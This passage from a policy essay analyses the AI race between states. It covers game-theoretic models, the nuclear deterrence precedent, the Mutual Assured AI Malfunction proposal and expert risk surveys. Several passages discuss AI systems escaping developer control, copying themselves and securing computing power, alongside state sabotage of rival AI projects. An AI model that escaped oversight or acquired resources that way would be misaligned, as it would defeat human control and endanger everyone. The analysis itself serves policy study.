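Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) address the question more directly in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries with the same information choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for risks such as uncontrolled AI, misuse and war.

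If a country accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace, its chance of being first rises from one half to 1 − *x*, where *x* is the slower country's chance. The expected benefit is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* − *B* is the value of coming first instead of second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this benefit is larger than the shared loss, *c*, and a stag hunt (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) if it is smaller. For example, if *x* is 20% and *A* − *B* is 10, accelerating is worth 3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared loss is 2 and a stag hunt when it is 4.

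Despite its title, the report doesn't find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. But however large the danger, a country won't hold back against an accelerating rival, because one accelerating country already exposes both to all of it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely.

They also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Each round without AGI brings the countries some ordinary return from their work. In the case with a cost of 2, where each country sticks to one pace throughout, a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round means that joint restraint lasts as long as the baseline pace returns at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI approaches.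 The baseline pace may not bring higher returns, since faster development tends to bring useful products sooner. But if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, and AGI is distant enough, restraint can last as long as both countries get more per round from joint restraint than from joint acceleration.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a winner that paused is safe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that pausing is the better choice against a pausing rival once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely. Against a racing rival, the harm has to be about 8.9 times the benefit. Pausing while the rival races cuts a state's chance of winning from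 50% to 18%, but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%.

In an uneven race, one state can pause while the other keeps racing. If one state would win 88% of the time when both chose the same pace, it pauses even against a racing rival once catastrophe would be about 1.4 times as bad as winning would be good. The weaker state keeps racing until catastrophe would be about 3.6 times as bad. Between those values, the leader's caution doesn't lead to joint restraint, because the weaker state uses the pause to try to overtake it.

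### Why the models disagree

The security function in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves out the catastrophe. This is equivalent to setting the risk to zero in the worked example, which makes racing the better choice at every value of *k*. The paper assumes that alignment slows the growth of capabilities, so it concludes that states will reduce alignment to the least they can get by with. Abraham and colleagues include the catastrophe in the payoffs, so their model can produce a stag hunt.

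How large the danger must be also depends on whether catastrophe is worse than failing to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings but does not harm its rival. If developers must be either always safe or always unsafe, only unsafe development is stable when the maximum risk is below 51.5%. Both are stable between 51.5% and 92.1%, and only safe development is stable above that. These thresholds are far higher than the 5% in the worked example, largely because the worst outcome for a developer is ending up with nothing.

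The other main source of disagreement is how much one state's restraint reduces the danger. Abraham and colleagues, like Tan, assume that it has no effect once the rival has chosen to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model it reduces the danger a little, because the careful state might still win. Fudenberg and Koh give it a larger effect, because the rival can respond by slowing down. A government deciding whether to race would need to know which of these assumptions fits its situation.

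### What the models cannot settle

Game theory cannot supply the values that go into these formulas. With a 10% risk, the worked example is a stag hunt if *k* is 0.5 and a prisoner's dilemma if it is 0.6, and nobody can measure a government's attitude to extinction that precisely. The formulas also use the probabilities that a government believes. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits alike, and note that different perceptions would change the countries' choices.

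The size of the prize is just as uncertain, given the doubts that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise about a decisive advantage. Suppose the winner in the worked example got 0.6 and the loser 0.4, with everything else unchanged. The threshold for restraint would fall from 5% to about 1% at a *k* of 0, and from 13.6% to about 3% at a *k* of 1. A government that came to expect less from winning might therefore be more willing to hold back, even if its estimate of the danger stayed the same.

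The models also cannot predict which of a stag hunt's two stable outcomes the states will reach. They treat each state as a single decision-maker, but Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration also has to win elections every four years, which can lead it to make decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

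## What mutual vulnerability ended in the nuclear rivalry, and what it did not

The Cold War is the closest thing to a historical test of whether a shared danger restrains rivals. From some point in the 1960s or early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable. They never went to war with each other, but they kept competing.

### Why a larger arsenal buys little

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz distinguished two ways of stopping an attack. Defence makes an attack hard to carry out, while deterrence makes the attacker expect a punishment that outweighs anything it could gain. A purely deterrent force works before a war starts, by convincing the other side that it would be destroyed even if its attack succeeded, but it protects nobody once the war has begun.

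The weapons that would deliver this punishment have to survive the attack. In the 1950s, many Americans measured their safety by counting bombers and rockets. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, objected in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that one outdated atomic bomb might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. He argued that deterrence comes from the ability to strike second. The superpowers therefore divided their weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an attacker would have to find and destroy all three.

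The side that retaliates has the advantage because it needs only a small fraction of its warheads to survive. Charles Glaser, writing in the *Book Review Roundtable* that Francis Gavin introduced, estimates that destroying a society would mean hitting between tens and a few hundred targets. Each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. Suppose that 200 warheads would be enough and that every surviving warhead reached its target. An attacker that destroyed 95% of a force of 10,000 would still face 500 warheads. It would have to destroy more than 98% to prevent the destruction of its own society, and its rival could raise that figure to 99% by doubling its force.

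An attacker with twice as many warheads as its rival would suffer the same retaliation, so extra weapons add little. Waltz also pointed out that better missiles don't make a rival's older ones obsolete, whereas the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, quotes him as saying that "force comparisons are irrelevant" if neither side can be confident of disarming the other.

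Carrying out this threat would be suicidal, so it is hard to believe that a government would do it over a quarrel about West Berlin. The economist Thomas Schelling answered that all-out war can happen without anyone choosing it, because a smaller conflict may get out of hand. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear strategy, argues that the theory depends on this fear. If leaders had perfect control over events, they could fight a conventional war and trust each other to stop there. So the fear of losing control, of a crisis rather than a machine, already helped keep the nuclear peace.

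### The theory of the nuclear revolution

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, set out the theory most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He expected that if neither superpower could win a war, they would stay at peace, have few crises and avoid pressing their advantages too far. Political outcomes would depend little on who had more weapons. Waltz thought further strategic arms racing was pointless.

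*Just Like Yesterday?* notes that the theory, like Powell's argument, also implies that nuclear rivals should worry less about relative gains. In Grieco's formula, *k* should have fallen a long way.

### An arms race under mutual vulnerability

In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Green found that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all pursued "counterforce", the ability to destroy Soviet nuclear forces. He studied American decisions between 1969 and 1979, when both sides already had more than enough weapons to destroy each other. His evidence includes programmes to make missiles accurate enough to hit hardened silos. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues debate his evidence in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021).

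The United States also became very good at finding Soviet submarines. A former senior intelligence official told Green and his co-author Austin Long that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every deployed Soviet submarine "on a signal". In 1976, the State Department estimated that an American first strike in the mid-1980s, with the new MX missile in service, could destroy nearly 90% of Soviet strategic warheads.

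Even 10% of the Soviet arsenal would have been hundreds of warheads, but that did not reassure Soviet planners. Long, writing in Gavin's roundtable, cites a Soviet memorandum from the 1980s that estimated the country's land-based missile forces could hit only 80 targets in retaliation, while planners thought they needed to hit 200. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, ordered his intelligence services to watch for signs of a surprise attack.

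Green argues that mutual vulnerability was fragile. A technical advance might end it, so each side had to keep improving its forces to be sure it could retaliate. He also argues that competition could be worthwhile even if neither side escaped mutual vulnerability, because it reassured allies and made the rival spend money where it was weakest. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was probably spending 16% to 25% of its output on the competition, compared with at most 7% or 8% for the United States.

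In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a nuclear stalemate is hard to reach, can erode, and leaves states with other worries, such as how to deter a conventional attack. In their view, better sensors, more accurate weapons and AI are now eroding the stalemate.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory used to blame the arms race largely on the armed forces and the defence industry. Green found little support for this in the declassified documents, which show that civilian leaders themselves repeatedly chose counterforce. Glaser thinks Green underestimates the military's influence, since presidents believed they needed its support to get treaties through the Senate. But he accepts that civilian leaders' enthusiasm for counterforce remains a puzzle.

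Jervis conceded more, acknowledging that Soviet forces were less secure than he had believed and that American leaders had been keener to escape vulnerability than he had realised. But he maintained that the theory was right about politics because, whatever weapons they bought, leaders on both sides bargained and handled crises assuming that an all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster.

Glaser adds, and Green accepts, that the competition never ended mutual vulnerability. Being able to reduce the damage from Soviet retaliation only modestly would have given an American president little bargaining power. But Glaser, who helped develop the theory, admits that it didn't allow for the possibility that a superpower could reasonably doubt its future ability to retaliate.

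China is the best example for the defenders. For decades it kept a small arsenal meant only for retaliation and did not try to match the superpowers. Fiona Cunningham, one of Green's reviewers, suggests that a book about Chinese strategy might be called "The Revolution that Succeeded". Green admits that his theory can't explain China's behaviour in the Cold War. But the example has weakened as China has begun to expand its arsenal. In 2022, the US Defense Department expected it to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

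The two sides disagree less than the titles of their books suggest. Green, Lieber and Press all accept that nuclear weapons made major war between their owners less likely, although statistical studies give mixed results. The defenders accept that the superpowers kept competing. Mutual vulnerability seems to have done much to keep the superpowers from fighting, but it had only a weak effect on the weapons they built.

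### Nuclear retaliation and loss of control compared

Loss of control of AI differs from nuclear retaliation in at least five ways:

| | Nuclear retaliation | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who causes the harm** | The rival, deliberately | An AI system, which may be the state's own |
| **How certain the harm is** | Nearly certain after an all-out attack, if the rival's forces survive | Disputed |
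| **Whether both sides can see the danger** | Largely | Poorly |
| **Whether one side's restraint protects it** | Yes, while it can still retaliate | Only in part, since a rival's AI may escape |
| **What the victor keeps** | Little or nothing | Its whole lead, if it avoids a catastrophe |

AI and nuclear weapons differ in visibility only by degree. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of those capabilities are often inaccurate. No government doubted what a nuclear warhead would do to a city, but parts of the nuclear balance were hidden too. American advances against submarines were so secret that Jervis, who had worked for the CIA, didn't appreciate them.

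The more serious difference is in how well a state that holds back is protected. A nuclear state can refrain from attacking without trusting its rival, because it can still retaliate if attacked, but a state that drops out of an AI race has no comparable protection against its rival's mistakes. The AI danger does have one advantage as a restraint in that it doesn't depend on a credible threat. An escaped system could harm the country that built it whether or not anyone was willing to retaliate.

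The most important difference between an AI race and a nuclear war may be the winner's position afterward. Some Cold War strategists defined winning a nuclear war as ending it in a better position than the enemy. Jervis objected that such a winner might still regret having fought. A state that won an AI race without losing control might have no such regret, so racing, unlike launching an all-out nuclear attack, is a gamble with a possible good outcome.

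An AI race looks more like a nuclear crisis than a nuclear attack. In a crisis, each side accepts some risk of a war that neither wants, hoping the other will back down. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares this to an auction in which the side willing to run the greater risk prevails. The superpowers took such risks over Berlin and Cuba. Their leaders could see a confrontation developing and step back, but AI developers might not know that a system was about to escape their control.

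### Would AI end nuclear vulnerability?

How much a state has to fear from losing an AI race depends on whether nuclear deterrence would still work afterwards. Fearon thinks it would, even if the winner had superintelligence. He doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, and he argues that a threatened state would find other ways to deliver its bombs. It could smuggle small ones into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release them from undersea drones near ports. If AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them.

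Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China or South Korea, but whose nuclear arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion. By the same logic, an economic boom driven by AI would not enable either the United States or China to conquer the other. Fearon concludes that the fear of coming second doesn't justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

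If Fearon is right, the case for restraint is stronger, because when the winner gains less, a smaller danger of catastrophe is enough to justify holding back. He also sees a common interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological and chemical weapons, though he expects controls to be difficult because the same research has so many benefits.

Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, and his argument gives little reassurance about them. Retaliation deters governments because they have cities and people to lose. An AI that had escaped its developers' control might have neither. Some of the limits he describes, such as incomplete information, would hamper it too, but it could do enormous damage without first disarming a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons might therefore protect a state from a rival with better AI but not from an AI acting on its own.

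Others expect AI to undermine deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report concerns that it could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences leak-proof. The Cold War gives these concerns some weight, since experts who thought Soviet submarines were invulnerable were wrong. Even then, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, believed that his country had too few computers to match the quality of American arms for a generation or two.

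The Soviet Union nevertheless kept its ability to retaliate. It modernised its submarines, changed how it operated them and began to deploy mobile missiles. Lieber and Press themselves accept that countries able to spend considerable resources can keep their forces survivable. This supports Fearon's view that countermeasures would work, but the Soviet Union had years to adapt, and a state facing rapid progress in AI might not. Fearon answers that the attacker would also be slow, because it would still have to build new weapons and train people to use them. He concedes that a scramble to restore deterrence could be dangerous in itself.

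Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, regardless of what it can do. A government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might still race, or attack its rival's AI facilities.

### What the precedent supports

The nuclear case gives almost no support to the idea that a shared danger ends competition. American leaders in the 1970s often acknowledged a stalemate but still looked for an advantage. If such a well-understood danger did not stop them from caring about their relative position, the disputed danger of losing control of AI is unlikely to do so.

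The nuclear rivalry supports the idea that a shared danger limits competition, but mainly where the forbidden act would almost certainly bring disaster. The superpowers avoided fighting each other but kept improving their weapons. They accepted limits on missile numbers, though Green shows that Washington wanted those limits partly to contain the Soviet advantage in numbers while it exploited its own advantage in technology. A ban on superintelligence would have to restrain development itself, which is what mutual vulnerability restrained least in the nuclear rivalry.

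The nuclear precedent best supports narrow cooperation during a race. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measures to prevent accidents while each was still working on ways to destroy the other's forces.

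## A danger that comes from a state's own system

Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat that a rival controls. The rival can announce the threat in advance, make it conditional on an attack, and hold back if no attack comes. By contrast, no government decides whether an accident happens in a state's own AI laboratory, so none can offer to withhold one in exchange for good behaviour.

Tan expresses the contrast in a formula. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike that has a probability *π* of disarming its rival. Success brings a prize, failure brings retaliation costing *D*, and the strike itself costs *I*. A state that waits survives, so waiting is worth zero. Striking pays only if the prize is larger than

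(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

If the strike takes 1 unit from the attacker's payoff, retaliation takes 100 and the chance of success is 50%, the prize has to be larger than 102 for the strike to be worthwhile. If retaliation takes 1,000, the prize has to be larger than 1,002, so worse retaliation makes waiting more attractive. In the race to AGI, a worse catastrophe doesn't favour waiting in this way, because the state that waits also suffers if the leader loses control.

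Threats are also unlikely to deter an escaped AI, especially one that could copy itself and secure its own computing power, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

### Care at home and accidents abroad

A government can make its own AI laboratories safer, which it can't do with a rival's missiles. It can test systems for longer, keep them off the internet and pay for more research on alignment. A government that fears an accident may therefore conclude that it needs better engineers rather than an agreement with its rival, and it may have fewer qualms about racing because it trusts its own precautions.

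Those precautions don't protect it from a rival's accident. A state that gives up its own project removes only the risk that project added.

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an external cost. The owner of a factory that pollutes a river has little selfish reason to count the losses of fishermen downstream. Suppose an AI project is worth 1 to the state building it, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 50 for that state and 950 for the rest of the world. A government that counts only its own losses would go ahead if the chance of catastrophe were below 2%. If it counted everyone's losses, it would go ahead only if the chance were below 0.1%. At a risk of 1%, the state building the project has an expected net gain of 0.5, while the rest of the world has an expected loss of 9.5.

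Unlike the factory owner, the builder of an AI system is exposed to the harm it might cause. If losing control would kill everyone, the builder has a strong selfish reason to be careful, and the more it values its own survival, the less its decision depends on whether it counts outsiders' losses. Counting those losses would change its decision most for accidents it expects to survive.

Survivable accidents also bring back the problem of relative gains, because they may harm one state more than another. Suppose an accident did 50 units of harm to the builder and 500 to its rival. In Grieco's formula, a builder with a *k* of just 0.2 would value this at −50 + 0.2 × 450, or +40, and so count its own accident as a gain. Few governments would reason so coldly, and the injured rival might retaliate, but accidents could plausibly harm states unevenly. In a 2026 analysis, RAND found that even a modest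 advantage in resilience could let a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead afterwards, and that resilience matters more as AI accidents become more severe and spread more easily.

### The least cautious developer decides

Even developers who give full weight to everyone's losses can cause a catastrophe by misjudging the risk. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several actors can do something that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgement about whether to do it. The most optimistic actor may then go ahead even if all the others think it unwise.

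Suppose five developers could each run the same unsafe AI system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them runs it.

| Number of developers | Each errs 5% of the time | Each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
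| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |

If the five developers followed a majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the risk would fall from 41% to just under 1%. But a developer in a race has reason to distrust a rival's vote to wait, because the rival would benefit from the delay.

The table probably overstates the danger, because developers who rely on the same flawed tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so extra developers add less risk. The curse is also fairly mild with only two decision-makers, but it gets worse if each country has several companies that can act without asking the government.

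### Fallout

Nuclear weapons also harmed the countries that built them, most obviously through fallout from tests. In March 1954, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that year. Over the following years, scientists found strontium-90 from tests in milk and children's teeth, including in the countries doing the testing.

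In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also prohibited any other nuclear explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, a rule that comes close to a legal definition of an external cost.

The treaty did much more to clean up testing than to reduce it. By the end of 1963, the United States had conducted about 350 tests and the Soviet Union about 220, more than 430 of them above ground, under water or in space. After 1963, the United States conducted about 680 more and the Soviet Union about 490, all underground. Together they averaged about 30 tests a year before the treaty and about 40 a year from then until 1992, when American testing ended. France and China didn't sign, and exploded more than 60 further bombs in the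 atmosphere.

So the superpowers did cooperate against a danger that came from their own weapons, while remaining rivals. They could do so because testing underground let them keep developing weapons without most of the fallout. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a reliable method of alignment or containment that let states keep building more capable systems. If one existed, states might adopt it as readily as the superpowers moved their tests underground. But if the danger comes from the capability itself, there may be no comparable way to keep building more capable systems while avoiding it.

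Fallout was also easier to police because atmospheric tests released debris that other countries could detect from a distance. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to tell those tests from earthquakes. A reckless AI project might produce no comparable signal until it failed.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause freezing temperatures across much of the Northern Hemisphere. In one scenario, a nuclear attack on cities with 100 megatons, about 1% of the world's arsenals, was enough. Sagan pointed out that a country that launched such an attack might ruin itself even if its victim never fired back.

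Nuclear winter resembles loss of control more closely than retaliation does, because the attacker's own act causes the harm, without any decision by an enemy. Scientists have also disagreed about nuclear winter, much as they do about loss of control. By 1986, other climate scientists were predicting a milder "nuclear autumn", and researchers still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

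The US Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter might be possible, but that this was no reason to change policy and strengthened the case for deterrence and for research on missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that year, later said that the research on nuclear winter had influenced him. It is hard to judge how much difference that research made, because fear of retaliation already discouraged a nuclear attack. A government tempted to build superintelligence would have only the danger from its own system to hold it back, unless its rivals gave it another reason.

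### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would do that. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their account, a state watching its rival race towards superintelligence is in danger if the rival loses control of the system and at the rival's mercy if it keeps control. Either way, the state has reason to stop the project, so it will try to sabotage it. A government that expects this sabotage will not start such a project. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD).

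The threat would make a state face consequences for the risk it imposes on others. A state can bargain with a rival that fears an accident, though not with the accident itself.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the rival's developers, then covertly steal or corrupt their work, for example by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack the computer systems that cool or power the data centres. Next, it could fire missiles at the data centres and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are easy to penetrate and disrupt.

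They believe that this standoff already exists in rough form and needs no treaty, only a shared recognition of the situation. But to keep it stable, each side would have to know which actions the other would treat as provocations and how it would respond. Governments would not bury or fortify their data centres, just as the superpowers limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They would build data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They would also accept inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running consumer services.

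They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They imagine, for example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress were only ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think loss of control would be likely if anyone tried this at full speed with present safeguards.

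### A first strike instead of a second

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards. He explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM requires each side to be permanently ready to strike first.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence in more detail in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it. The victim's weapons will probably survive and reach their targets, the weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that MAIM clearly lacks four of these seven features (an obvious red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and may lack the other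 three.

Hendrycks and Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say the critics are using the wrong test, because MAIM depends on pre-emption. A state doesn't need forces that can survive an attack to sabotage a project before it is finished, and fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

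This answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but it means Mazarr is right that the peace would depend on readiness to strike first. It also doesn't answer the objections about visibility and red lines, which are more serious for a strategy of pre-emption because the attacker has to judge when a project has become dangerous enough to attack.

### Where the line would be

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that deterrence needs a line that a state must cross to reach the forbidden outcome, and that its rivals can define and monitor. He considers an intelligence recursion a poor line because it comes so late. If it moved faster than expected, rivals might not have time to respond. A state could also approach it by "salami slicing", automating a little more of its research each month without ever giving its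 rivals a clear reason to attack.

The second worry has become more concrete. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably already visible, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering work on AI. No government has treated this as grounds for attack.

Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a state can't tell when to carry out its threat.

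Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair reply where a cautious developer is concerned, but it is less helpful to the state making the threat, which still has to decide, on poor information, whether to attack a nuclear power.

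If every rival can sabotage a project, the most alarmed government also decides for all of them, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If five rivals each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would attack it. Mazarr and RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

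### Whether sabotage would deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also objected that a threat of sabotage gives a state little incentive to stop its AI project. The state loses the project if it stops, and also if it continues and the sabotage succeeds, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose a state expects to gain *V* from an undisturbed project, after allowing for the risk of an accident. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and *c* how much worse being sabotaged is than stopping voluntarily. Compared with stopping, carrying on is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qc*, so the threat of sabotage deters the state only if *q* is above *V*/(*V* + *c*). If *c* is zero, the threat fails to deter unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *V* is 10, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91% of the time when *c* is 1, but only more than 50% of the time when *c* is 10.

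The threat is therefore least effective against the governments that most need deterring. A government that dismisses accidents has a higher *V* than one that takes them seriously, so deterring it requires a much stronger threat.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be close to 91% reliable. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence that he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both carried on at a slower pace. Mazarr and his colleagues add that an attacker without nuclear weapons couldn't hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other country.

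Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a determined state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

If states can't make sabotage reliable, the alternative is to raise *c* by threatening punishment beyond the loss of the project. Abecassis considers this much more dangerous, because it means attacking things other than AI. The target could also make its own threats. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

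Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. If so, the military steps on the escalation ladder would favour the leading state, whose project MAIM is supposed to restrain.

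Leaders would be more willing to attack if they believed AI was about to become extremely powerful. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees this as a trap for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI might become could make war more likely. Warnings about loss of control create the same problem, because MAIM can restrain reckless projects only if governments fear them, and that fear could also start a war.

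### What remains of the proposal

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state from building superintelligence. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push developers towards safer ones, and a state that insisted on protecting its project would have to spend money and time on defences. They hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can verify each other's restraint. They also argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself, and that states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy.

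That last argument is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't show that encouraging sabotage would help. Covert attacks might even cause the accident they were meant to prevent. A state that corrupted a rival's training data to weaken its AI could instead make that AI less predictable. The target also couldn't easily tell whether the saboteur feared a loss of control over AI or simply wanted to catch up.

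Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps for the case in which the United States leads. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These are personal estimates, but they show how a plan can look plausible at every step and still be more likely to fail than to work.

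The critics disagree about what to do instead. Abecassis wants to keep the threat but apply it much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to detect and stop, but stopping them would mean giving up or delaying many of AI's benefits. It would also turn MAIM into something close to a ban on advanced AI, backed by force.

Mazarr, by contrast, sees little need for pre-emption, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Meanwhile, he would have the United States keep up in AI, watch its rivals closely and make its data centres and society harder to disrupt. Mueller has since developed a similar idea with David Frelinger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy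 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), they recommend deterring AI-related conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

These proposals would probably make war less likely than MAIM would, but they would lose most of MAIM's ability to prevent accidents. If a data centre can withstand sabotage, rivals cannot shut it down when its owner is reckless. They have to rely on the owner's caution, which depends on how likely the owner thinks an accident is.

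## Disagreement about how likely loss of control is

Yann LeCun puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity below 0.01%. Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, so a lack of expertise can't explain the gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists these estimates, also includes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9%. The figures are not strictly comparable, since some people mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of human power.

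### Surveys and forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The survey predates three years of rapid progress. Each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the question covered any future advance in AI, 5% when it set a limit of 100 years, and 10% when it covered only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control AI.

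Those answers are inconsistent, because failure to control AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction and can't be likelier than all the ways combined. Different researchers answered each version of the question, and the change in wording apparently doubled the median.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

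Scientific American ran an article criticising the survey, titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Self-selection can distort such figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event gave an average of 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers. But self-selection probably doesn't explain the researchers' median.

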